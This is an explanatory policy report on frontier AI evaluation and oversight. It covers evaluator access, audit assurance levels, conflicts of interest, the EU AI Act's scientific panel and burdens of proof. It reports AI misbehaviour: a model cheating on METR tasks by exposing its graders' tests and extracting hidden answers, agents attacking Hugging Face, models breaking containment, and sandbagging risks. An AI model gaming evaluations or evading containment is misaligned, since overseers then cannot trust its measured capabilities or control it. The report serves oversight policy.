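Outside evaluators can have too little time to test a model thoroughly. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum working conditions that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio therefore had at most a fifth of that time to test a flagship model in a field where missing a dangerous capability could be catastrophic.

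Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms because they hold all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. The same imbalance affects evaluators' access to models. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access any customer has, and only a few had early or privileged access. Most evaluators therefore saw models only with their safeguards on.

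What gets published also depends heavily on the developer. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, but system cards often give few details of how outside evaluators reached their results and sometimes don't name them. No common standard specifies what a report must include. The contracts are mostly confidential, although OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts for pre-release testing. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The letter also asks companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

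Evaluation would remain scientifically difficult even with more time and access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the settings in which testers obtained them. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that each step from testing a single model to testing a system, and then several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. Mallen still thinks the tests have produced strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

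The laboratories have responded mainly by promising closer access, through the embedded schemes and the accord. They also have reasons to limit access, because an evaluator who can inspect a model's weights could leak them or have them stolen. Other industries manage comparable risks with monitored devices, on-site work and secure rooms. OpenMined, which builds software for sharing sensitive data, has tested a technical safeguard with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The test used protected areas of a chip to keep each side's material hidden from the other, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

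### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lower levels the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it, and at the higher levels the auditor assumes that the company might be lying.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What could still escape the auditor | When the paper thought it feasible |
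|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with the safety filters on and off; some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any concealment | Already, in early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; safety documents; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
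| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

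The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present, and its timelines assume heavy investment. Even the higher costs look modest compared with the cost of building a frontier system, so the shortage of skilled people and workable methods is a stronger objection than money.

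If AAL-1 auditors spend three weeks testing a model through an API, with its filters off, and find no sign that it could coach a novice through making a weapon, a regulator should not treat their report as proof that the model is below the legal threshold. An AAL-2 audit supports a negative finding better, because auditors would repeat some of the company's internal tests, look for signs of sandbagging and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

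Auditors can also assess one model correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which the paper calls an abstraction error. They might approve a flagship chatbot without examining an internal version that has fewer safeguards and wider permissions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit confined to released products would not have covered them. The paper proposes examining the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how its executives make decisions. Each conclusion would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse when one of them changed.

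The paper is a proposal, and several of its many contributors work for groups that could carry out or promote such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Its cost and feasibility estimates therefore come partly from people with an interest in a market for audits, though that does not make the scale wrong.

### When the developer pays the checker

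An outsider who depends on the developer for money or access shares some of the developer's conflict of interest. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. METR has acknowledged that its early access and free computing give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. It also shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, and some of those working on the project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. METR says it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own methods. Accenture, Anthropic's embedded evaluator, also has a contract to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release, and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment.

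None of this proves that any evaluator softened a finding. METR's openness counts in its favour, since readers can allow for a conflict they know about. Ties are also hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has promoted laws on independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

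*Frontier AI Auditing* would ban fees that depend on the result, but it acknowledges that this is not enough, because auditors may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. It would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require breaks between jobs in industry and in auditing, and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other fields set that limit at 10% or 15%, which may be too low for an industry with so few frontier companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper calls for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. It also proposes an oversight body modelled on the American board that inspects and disciplines financial auditors, which Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed.

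Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests paying evaluators from a common pool funded by companies and governments, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence that such a change can work comes from a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to undergo a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

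The experiment placed about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, and the researchers used repeat measurements there to see how accurate the old system was.

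Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but in repeat measurements 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

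The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted only the common fund, and let developers keep choosing their evaluators, could not count on the same result. SB 813 changes even less, since it lets the assessed company pay at market rates and forbids only fees that depend on the outcome. That rule would not have removed the main temptation in Gujarat, where the plant could hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

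The Gujarat scheme's repeat tests and random assignment would be harder to reproduce for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but a second evaluator of an AI model may use better prompts and get a different score even if the first was honest. Repeat tests would need an agreed method, and the developer would have to preserve the exact model version that the first evaluator tested. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and few groups can safely test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A regulator could still appoint the evaluator from a short list, rather than let the developer choose, and pay a second group to recheck some results.

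### The breast implants that kept their certificate

Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution they could measure. A certifier can also fail because the client hides the evidence, as happened with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Under EU law, PIP could put the European safety mark on its products only after a notified body, a private certifier authorised by a government, had approved its quality system. PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

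Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

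Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the substitution. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty under the directive then in force to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to find out. Whether a certifier that failed in this duty owed patients compensation was a matter for national law. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In 2021, however, the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards victims in France.

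EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. The equivalent for AI would be spot checks on the running system and on the developer's computing records. The auditing paper reserves such checks mostly for its higher levels. But surprise visits would not stop a model from sandbagging.

The law on AI certifiers' liability is even less settled. SB 813 does not make anyone liable merely for failing to comply with one of its standards. Liability would give a certifier a reason to look harder, but a small non-profit could not pay for a catastrophe and might stop testing the riskiest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Under such a rule, a certifier that announced every visit and never looked at the records, as TÜV Rheinland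 did, would be protected only if the best practices of the time allowed it.

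## When a panel of scientists raises the alarm

Outside evaluators and certifiers usually need a developer's permission, and often its money, to do their work, but the EU's scientific panel needs neither. Its 60 members can send the AI Office a formal warning about a general-purpose model, known as a qualified alert, whether or not the developer has cooperated with them. They cannot classify or restrict the model themselves. The AI Office must evaluate the warning but can then decide not to act.

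### Who sits on the panel

The panel's founding rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). They allow at most 60 members, of whom at least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The Commission took applications between June and September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and appointed the members on 1 June 2026. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Most members work at universities, and the Commission lists capability evaluation, offensive hacking and measuring compute among their specialities. Their chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at the University of Cambridge.

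Members may not work for any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their impartiality. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including any arising from the circumstances of close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies.

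The rules do less to separate members from the regulator. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission also appoints the chair, on the members' recommendation. It pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative do so unpaid. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, is also a panel member, so he could vote on whether to send the office an alert.

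### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Only the second kind of alert concerns a capability trigger. The panel could send a risk alert about a model much less capable than the leading ones, for instance if criminals were using it to attack hospitals in several countries.

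The procedure runs as follows:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They write down the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts, their reasons and anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves.
3. At least 31 of the 60 members vote for the alert. The rule counts all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure may also provide for a "silence procedure", in which members who raise no objection normally count as agreeing.
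4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which let it demand information, test the model or request changes, or to close the alert.
6. If it chooses to act, it first informs the European AI Board. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads a task, and two contributors to advise the Commission.

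After an alert that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the Commission can also designate it.

The decision in step 5 can take much longer than two weeks. The two weeks start when the AI Office receives a "complete" alert, and an alert stops being complete when the office asks for more information. If the panel submits an alert on 1 March, the decision is due by 15 March. But if the office sends questions on 12 March and the panel answers on 10 April, the deadline moves to 24 April. The regulation does not limit how many times the office may ask. A panel that cannot answer, perhaps because only the developer has the information, could wait indefinitely.

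The AI Office also doesn't have to explain why it closes an alert. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company data or a national authority's request for the panel's help, so the lack of a similar requirement for alerts is hard to justify.

An alert may nevertheless let the AI Office test a model with its safeguards off when it otherwise could not. The office's ordinary testing power does not clearly apply to a model that is below the compute threshold and whose developer has met every duty. After an alert, Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and the matter may be whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

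### Suspicion without the company's data

The panel can ask for a developer's internal documents, but the AI Office controls whether it gets them. At least 20 of the 60 members must authorise a rapporteur to make the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the developer's trade secrets, and has the same power to pause this period. If it agrees, the Commission sends the developer a formal demand. The office can still withhold the reply from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security.

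A request for data needs fewer votes than an alert, but it also needs the consent of the office that would receive the alert. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time. If 31 members voted for an alert, at least 28 of them would be relying on what three colleagues told them about the documents. The rules also assume that the secretariat has already appointed a rapporteur. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may not have one, and would then have to wait for an appointment before asking for data.

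However, the panel needs only a reason to suspect, and it can often find one in public information. The software agent in the earlier designation example, which was trained below the compute threshold, is on public sale, so panel members could give it the same autonomy tests as the leading models. A comparable score would be good grounds for an alert. They could also estimate a developer's compute from the size of its data centres, or look in a system card for choices that lowered a score. If three members want a public hearing, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one, and the secretariat must publish its conclusions.

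These methods work less well for the weapons threshold. A panel member who tests a released model as a customer runs into its safeguards, and nobody outside the company can test an unreleased one. Even the regulator has struggled to get access. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. A panel that works from public evidence will therefore tend to raise the alarm after something has gone wrong, when an alert is less useful.

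In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the AI Office could do this, a panel alert backed by little evidence would be more useful, because the office could quickly find out whether the panel was right.

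### The October meeting and the question of an alert

The panel's first prominent task came from the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Virkkunen convened a special meeting on 9 October to discuss them, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and the use of AI to build better AI. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

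Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that calls the cases the first test of the Act's limits. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court rejected that interpretation, the panel would also have less power to warn about unreleased models, because Article 90 covers only general-purpose models as the Act defines them.

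After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. Members influenced a demand for company data without first gathering 20 votes. But this informal route depends on the AI Office's goodwill and does not in itself entitle members to see the answers.

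There was no public sign of a qualified alert by 25 November 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, does not mention one. Members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention an alert either, although Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the panel at that meeting, on 18 November. This is fairly good evidence that the panel had not sent one, but not proof, because the regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish includes members' names, opinions and the results of hearings, but not alerts. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the AI Office was already questioning the companies.

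### Evaluators with a vote

Several panel members come from organisations that test models for developers or governments. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for weaknesses. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits.

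The ban on contracts with developers applies to the member personally. A member whose employer tests models for OpenAI has no contract with OpenAI, but the employer may lose early access if the panel issues an alert about an OpenAI model. METR already has ties to developers and a contract with the Commission, and a person with a METR background now has a vote on the panel. Virkkunen has also spoken about incidents at evaluation organisations, so an inquiry into how models escape could involve a member's own employer.

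A published declaration lets readers see such a tie but does not remove it. Excluding everyone with ties would make a panel more likely to accept a weak test at face value, because few people know how much further a model gets after a week of skilled elicitation, and many of them learned it while working for evaluators or developers. If they do serve on a panel, they may be unable to use some of what they know, since evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements with developers.

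An alert needs 31 votes, which gives some protection because a handful of evaluators can neither force one through nor block one on their own. The choice of rapporteur matters more, because the rapporteur sees the data and frames the case. The regulation lists conflicts of interest among the factors the Commission may consider when it assigns tasks. A sensible further rule would bar members from voting on models their employers have tested but let them give evidence about those models. This would make alerts harder to pass, because they need a majority of all members, not just of those voting. If ten members stood aside, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%.

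### Two panels that advised while others decided

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar division of labour. Under the International Health Regulations, an emergency committee of experts advises on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", and the director-general decides. The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when WHO knew of fewer than 600 confirmed cases. Its members were almost evenly split. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency and objected that the rules allowed only a yes-or-no decision. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had reported more than 7,700 cases and the virus was spreading between people in three other countries. The committee recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day.

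An independent review requested by WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee therefore lost about eight days. The review was harsher about February 2020, which it called a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen even though WHO had issued the highest alarm it could then give.

The EU panel could be split in the same way. If 30 members thought a model had crossed the threshold and 30 did not, the panel could not send an alert, and the AI Office might never formally learn how close the vote was. At WHO, the chair told reporters about the division, so governments knew that half the experts were already alarmed. The director-general could also act despite a split. In July 2022, Tedros declared mpox an emergency although nine committee members opposed this and only six supported it. The Commission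 can likewise act without an alert, but it could do so better if it received the result of every vote.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) overrode a clear warning from its outside advisers about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the company Biogen. One large trial had shown a benefit and another had not. In November 2020, the FDA asked the advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

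The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a ground that the committee had not voted on. It used accelerated approval, which let it treat the drug's removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, as a sign of likely benefit. The FDA had the legal power to do this, and it required Biogen to run another trial. Three advisers resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials, and a congressional investigation criticised how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024.

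The advisers did not stop the approval, but they had voted in public and published their reasons, so the insurer, Congress and doctors could compare the decision with the advice and act on their own judgement. But if the AI Office closed an alert, outsiders might not know that the panel had sent one. Panel members who wanted to protest would have to be careful, because they have signed confidentiality declarations and the Commission can dismiss those who break them.

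### What an alarm can do

Scientists can raise an alarm on evidence that would not support a binding decision. An alert does not oblige the developer to do anything, so a mistaken one means some extra work for the AI Office and, at most, some questions or tests for the developer. The panel can therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than a regulator restricting a model could. Its members also do not have to decide what should be done about a model, which makes it easier for them to say that it looks dangerous when the remedy would be expensive.

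A public warning is faster still. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up and that is separate from the EU panel, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) alongside its assessment of the Hugging Face attack. It appeared on 21 September, before the EU panel's special meeting, and warned that stopping the attack gave no assurance that people could keep more capable agents under control. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. The UN panel could address the public directly, but no regulator has to respond to it within two weeks.

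The EU panel could combine the two approaches, since it can also write opinions. The secretariat must publish these unless they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. If the AI Office closed an alert that panel members thought well founded, they could set out their scientific concerns in an opinion. More simply, the Commission could publish the number of alerts it receives, the size of each majority and a short reason for each closure. It could delay details that would help an attacker or expose a trade secret.

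## Who must prove what when the evidence is unclear

The EU's scientific panel needs only a reason for suspicion to send an alert. A body that imposes duties needs stronger evidence, which tests of AI capabilities often don't provide. When the evidence could support either conclusion, the outcome depends on who must produce evidence, who must persuade the decision-maker, and how convinced the decision-maker must be.

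### Three rules for doubtful cases

The side with the duty to produce evidence loses if nobody brings any, and the side with the duty to persuade loses if the decider has heard everything and still can't choose. The standard of proof sets how convinced the decider must be, which in most civil cases means "more likely than not" and in criminal cases "beyond reasonable doubt". The duty to produce evidence is much easier to meet than the duty to persuade. According to *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, lawyers sometimes require only a "scintilla of evidence", and sometimes enough for reasonable people to disagree.

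If California's attorney general sued a developer for ignoring a threshold in its own safety framework, the state would normally have to both produce evidence of the violation and persuade the judge that it occurred. If the developer never ran the relevant test, the state might have no evidence to produce, and the case could fail before anyone considered how dangerous the model was. A rule requiring the developer to produce test results would give the judge evidence to weigh, but the state would still lose if the results were ambiguous, unless the developer also had to persuade the judge that it had complied.

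Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, lists the usual reasons for giving one side the burden of proof. Two of them are that the side seeking to change the status quo should carry it and that the side with readier access to the facts should carry it. For AI, the second reason clearly supports placing the burden on the developer. It is debatable which side the first reason favors, because the regulator wants to add duties and the developer wants to release something new.

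### How the compute line moves the burden in the EU

A regulator would ordinarily have to justify placing a model in a regulated class. The EU AI Act changes this for models above a compute threshold. Under Article 51(2), in the European Commission's online text, the law presumes that these models have high-impact capabilities, so nobody has to test them first. The presumption is rebuttable, which means it holds until the affected party shows otherwise.

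Article 52 then lets the developer send, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". Under Article 52(3), the European Commission must reject those arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer has not been able to demonstrate its case. So above the threshold, the developer has to produce the evidence and persuade the Commission.

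The Act leaves the standard of proof vague. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks whether a developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, wording close to the test for large platforms under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Calling a presumption into question requires less than disproving it, but the doubt has to be obvious. A developer with a reasonable but contestable case would probably lose. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires.

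A developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. That standard is relative, so the developer only has to show that its model trails the most advanced ones, which is easier than showing that it is harmless. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, training data, expected tools and context length (how much text it can take in at once). It will give weight to how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A university group could plausibly get an exception for a general-purpose model that it trained inefficiently with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that scores far behind the leaders. The developer of a model trained with ten times that compute would start with a much weaker case.

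Alternatively, a developer can concede that its model has the capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for this argument. A model whose filters block every question about weapons would remain in the class, although the filters could help the developer meet its duty to reduce risk. This is sensible, since filters can fail and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them. But the guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

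Timing adds to the developer's difficulty. The developer presents its arguments with its notification, which may be due before training starts, yet the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Even if the Commission accepts those arguments, it can still designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria. No attempt at rebuttal appears to have become public.

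Under the presumption, the burden of proof can differ for two models with the same middling test scores. If one was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 1.1 × 10^25, the Commission has to make the case for designating the first, while the developer has to make the case for excluding the second. Since the Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%, the choice of estimating method could decide who carries the burden.

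### Setting the standard by the cost of mistakes

How convinced a decider should be before treating a trigger as crossed depends on the loss each kind of mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the trigger. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, such as needless testing, delay and missed benefits. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, meaning the harm that the extra duties would have prevented, minus the burden those duties would have imposed.

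If the decider treats the model as having crossed, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the decider treats it as below the trigger, the expected cost of error is *p* × *M*. Treating the trigger as crossed is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the probability threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

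Page reached the same kind of rule for chemicals, using a hypothetical anti-nausea drug that might cause birth defects. Ten million women each gain relief worth $30 more than it costs to supply, a total benefit of $300 million. If the drug is harmful, 1,000 children each suffer $1 million of damage, a total of $1 billion. Holding the manufacturer liable discourages similar drugs, so a court should impose liability when the probability of harm times $1 billion exceeds $300 million, that is, when the probability is above 30%. In the formula, *F* is the $300 million benefit and *M* is $700 million, the damage minus that benefit.

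Page argues that the standard of proof should vary with the hazard, because a ruling also affects all the other users and possible victims. This is easy to miss in a single lawsuit, where wrongly awarding one family $1 million costs as much as wrongly refusing it, so the ordinary 50% standard looks right.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the 50% standard of proof owes much of its appeal to being an obvious round figure. Doctors deciding whether to operate consider how likely the patient is to be ill, and how much surgery would help a sick patient or harm a healthy one. Kaplow considers medicine a fairly close comparison for rules that regulate future conduct, as capability triggers do. He also points out that high stakes alone don't justify a stricter or looser standard. If wrongly applying a rule and wrongly failing to apply it both become ten times as harmful, the standard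 stays the same.

The proof needed to find that a model has crossed the legal threshold should depend as much on what the finding leads to as on the danger. Suppose that extra testing and a ban on release would each avert a loss of $2 billion, net of their cost, if the model is dangerous. If it is not, the tests waste $100 million and the ban wastes $2 billion. The tests are then worth requiring if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 4.8%, and the ban if it is above 50%. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous should therefore be tested but stay on the market.

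The formula is weak because nobody knows *M* for an engineered pandemic, and *p* is often little more than an informed guess. A large enough *M* also makes the rule useless for sorting models. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and almost any model capable of conversation would cross it. A decider using the rule would therefore also have to require some minimum of real evidence. Developers will also react to the standard. Kaplow warns that fear of mistaken findings can deter useful activity, and a developer might also avoid tests whose results could count against it.

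### A trial of novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology shows how much the choice of rule matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. The scorers did not know who had used AI.

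Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so the trial was too small for the much lower rates they found. They calculated afterwards that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

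Other results favoured AI. Participants who had it were ahead at 21 of 22 procedural steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a lower success rate with AI) to 2.62. It put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

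Imagine a law with a trigger at the point where AI doubles a novice's success rate on a typical task. If the uncertainty in the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that closely reproduces the reported 85.5%, the chance that AI at least doubled the rate is about 13%. The same data then lead to different results under different rules:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Regulator must show some benefit from AI with 95% confidence | Regulator fails, because the probability is 85.5% |
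| Regulator must show that some benefit is more likely than not | Regulator succeeds |
| Regulator must show that a doubling is more likely than not | Regulator fails, because the probability is about 13% |
| Developer must rule out a doubling with 95% confidence | Developer fails, because the interval extends to 2.62 |
| Developer must rule out a tripling with 95% confidence | Developer succeeds |
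| Cost rule for a doubling, with a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm | Treat the trigger as crossed, because 13% exceeds 4.8% |

Under the cost rule, the answer for a doubling changes once a miss is considered about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing that ratio is a judgement about society's priorities that more laboratory data would not settle.

More data would narrow the other uncertainty, but collecting it would take many people and a long time. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than four times as many people as this trial had, and each would spend eight weeks in a laboratory. Developers would have replaced the models by the time the results came out.

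A decider would also have to consider the trial's limits. The researchers chose the pooled statistical model after seeing how few participants had finished. The tasks left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, so success in the trial does not show that someone could carry out the whole process alone. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI models to analyse, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. AI models have also improved since, so 13% is more likely too low than too high for a current one.

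### Three readings of one model

Testers may not agree on which attempts count. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

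METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

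If a law set its trigger at 50 hours, the model would be below it on the first reading, probably above it on the second, and far above it on the third. Each way of counting has a rationale. A model that breaks the rules hasn't shown that it can do the task as intended, but it has shown some skill at exploiting software, which matters if the trigger concerns hacking. A regulator that had to prove the model crossed the threshold would struggle to justify the second or third reading, while a developer that had to prove it hadn't would struggle to justify relying on the first alone. Legislators could avoid part of this dispute by fixing the scoring rule in advance.

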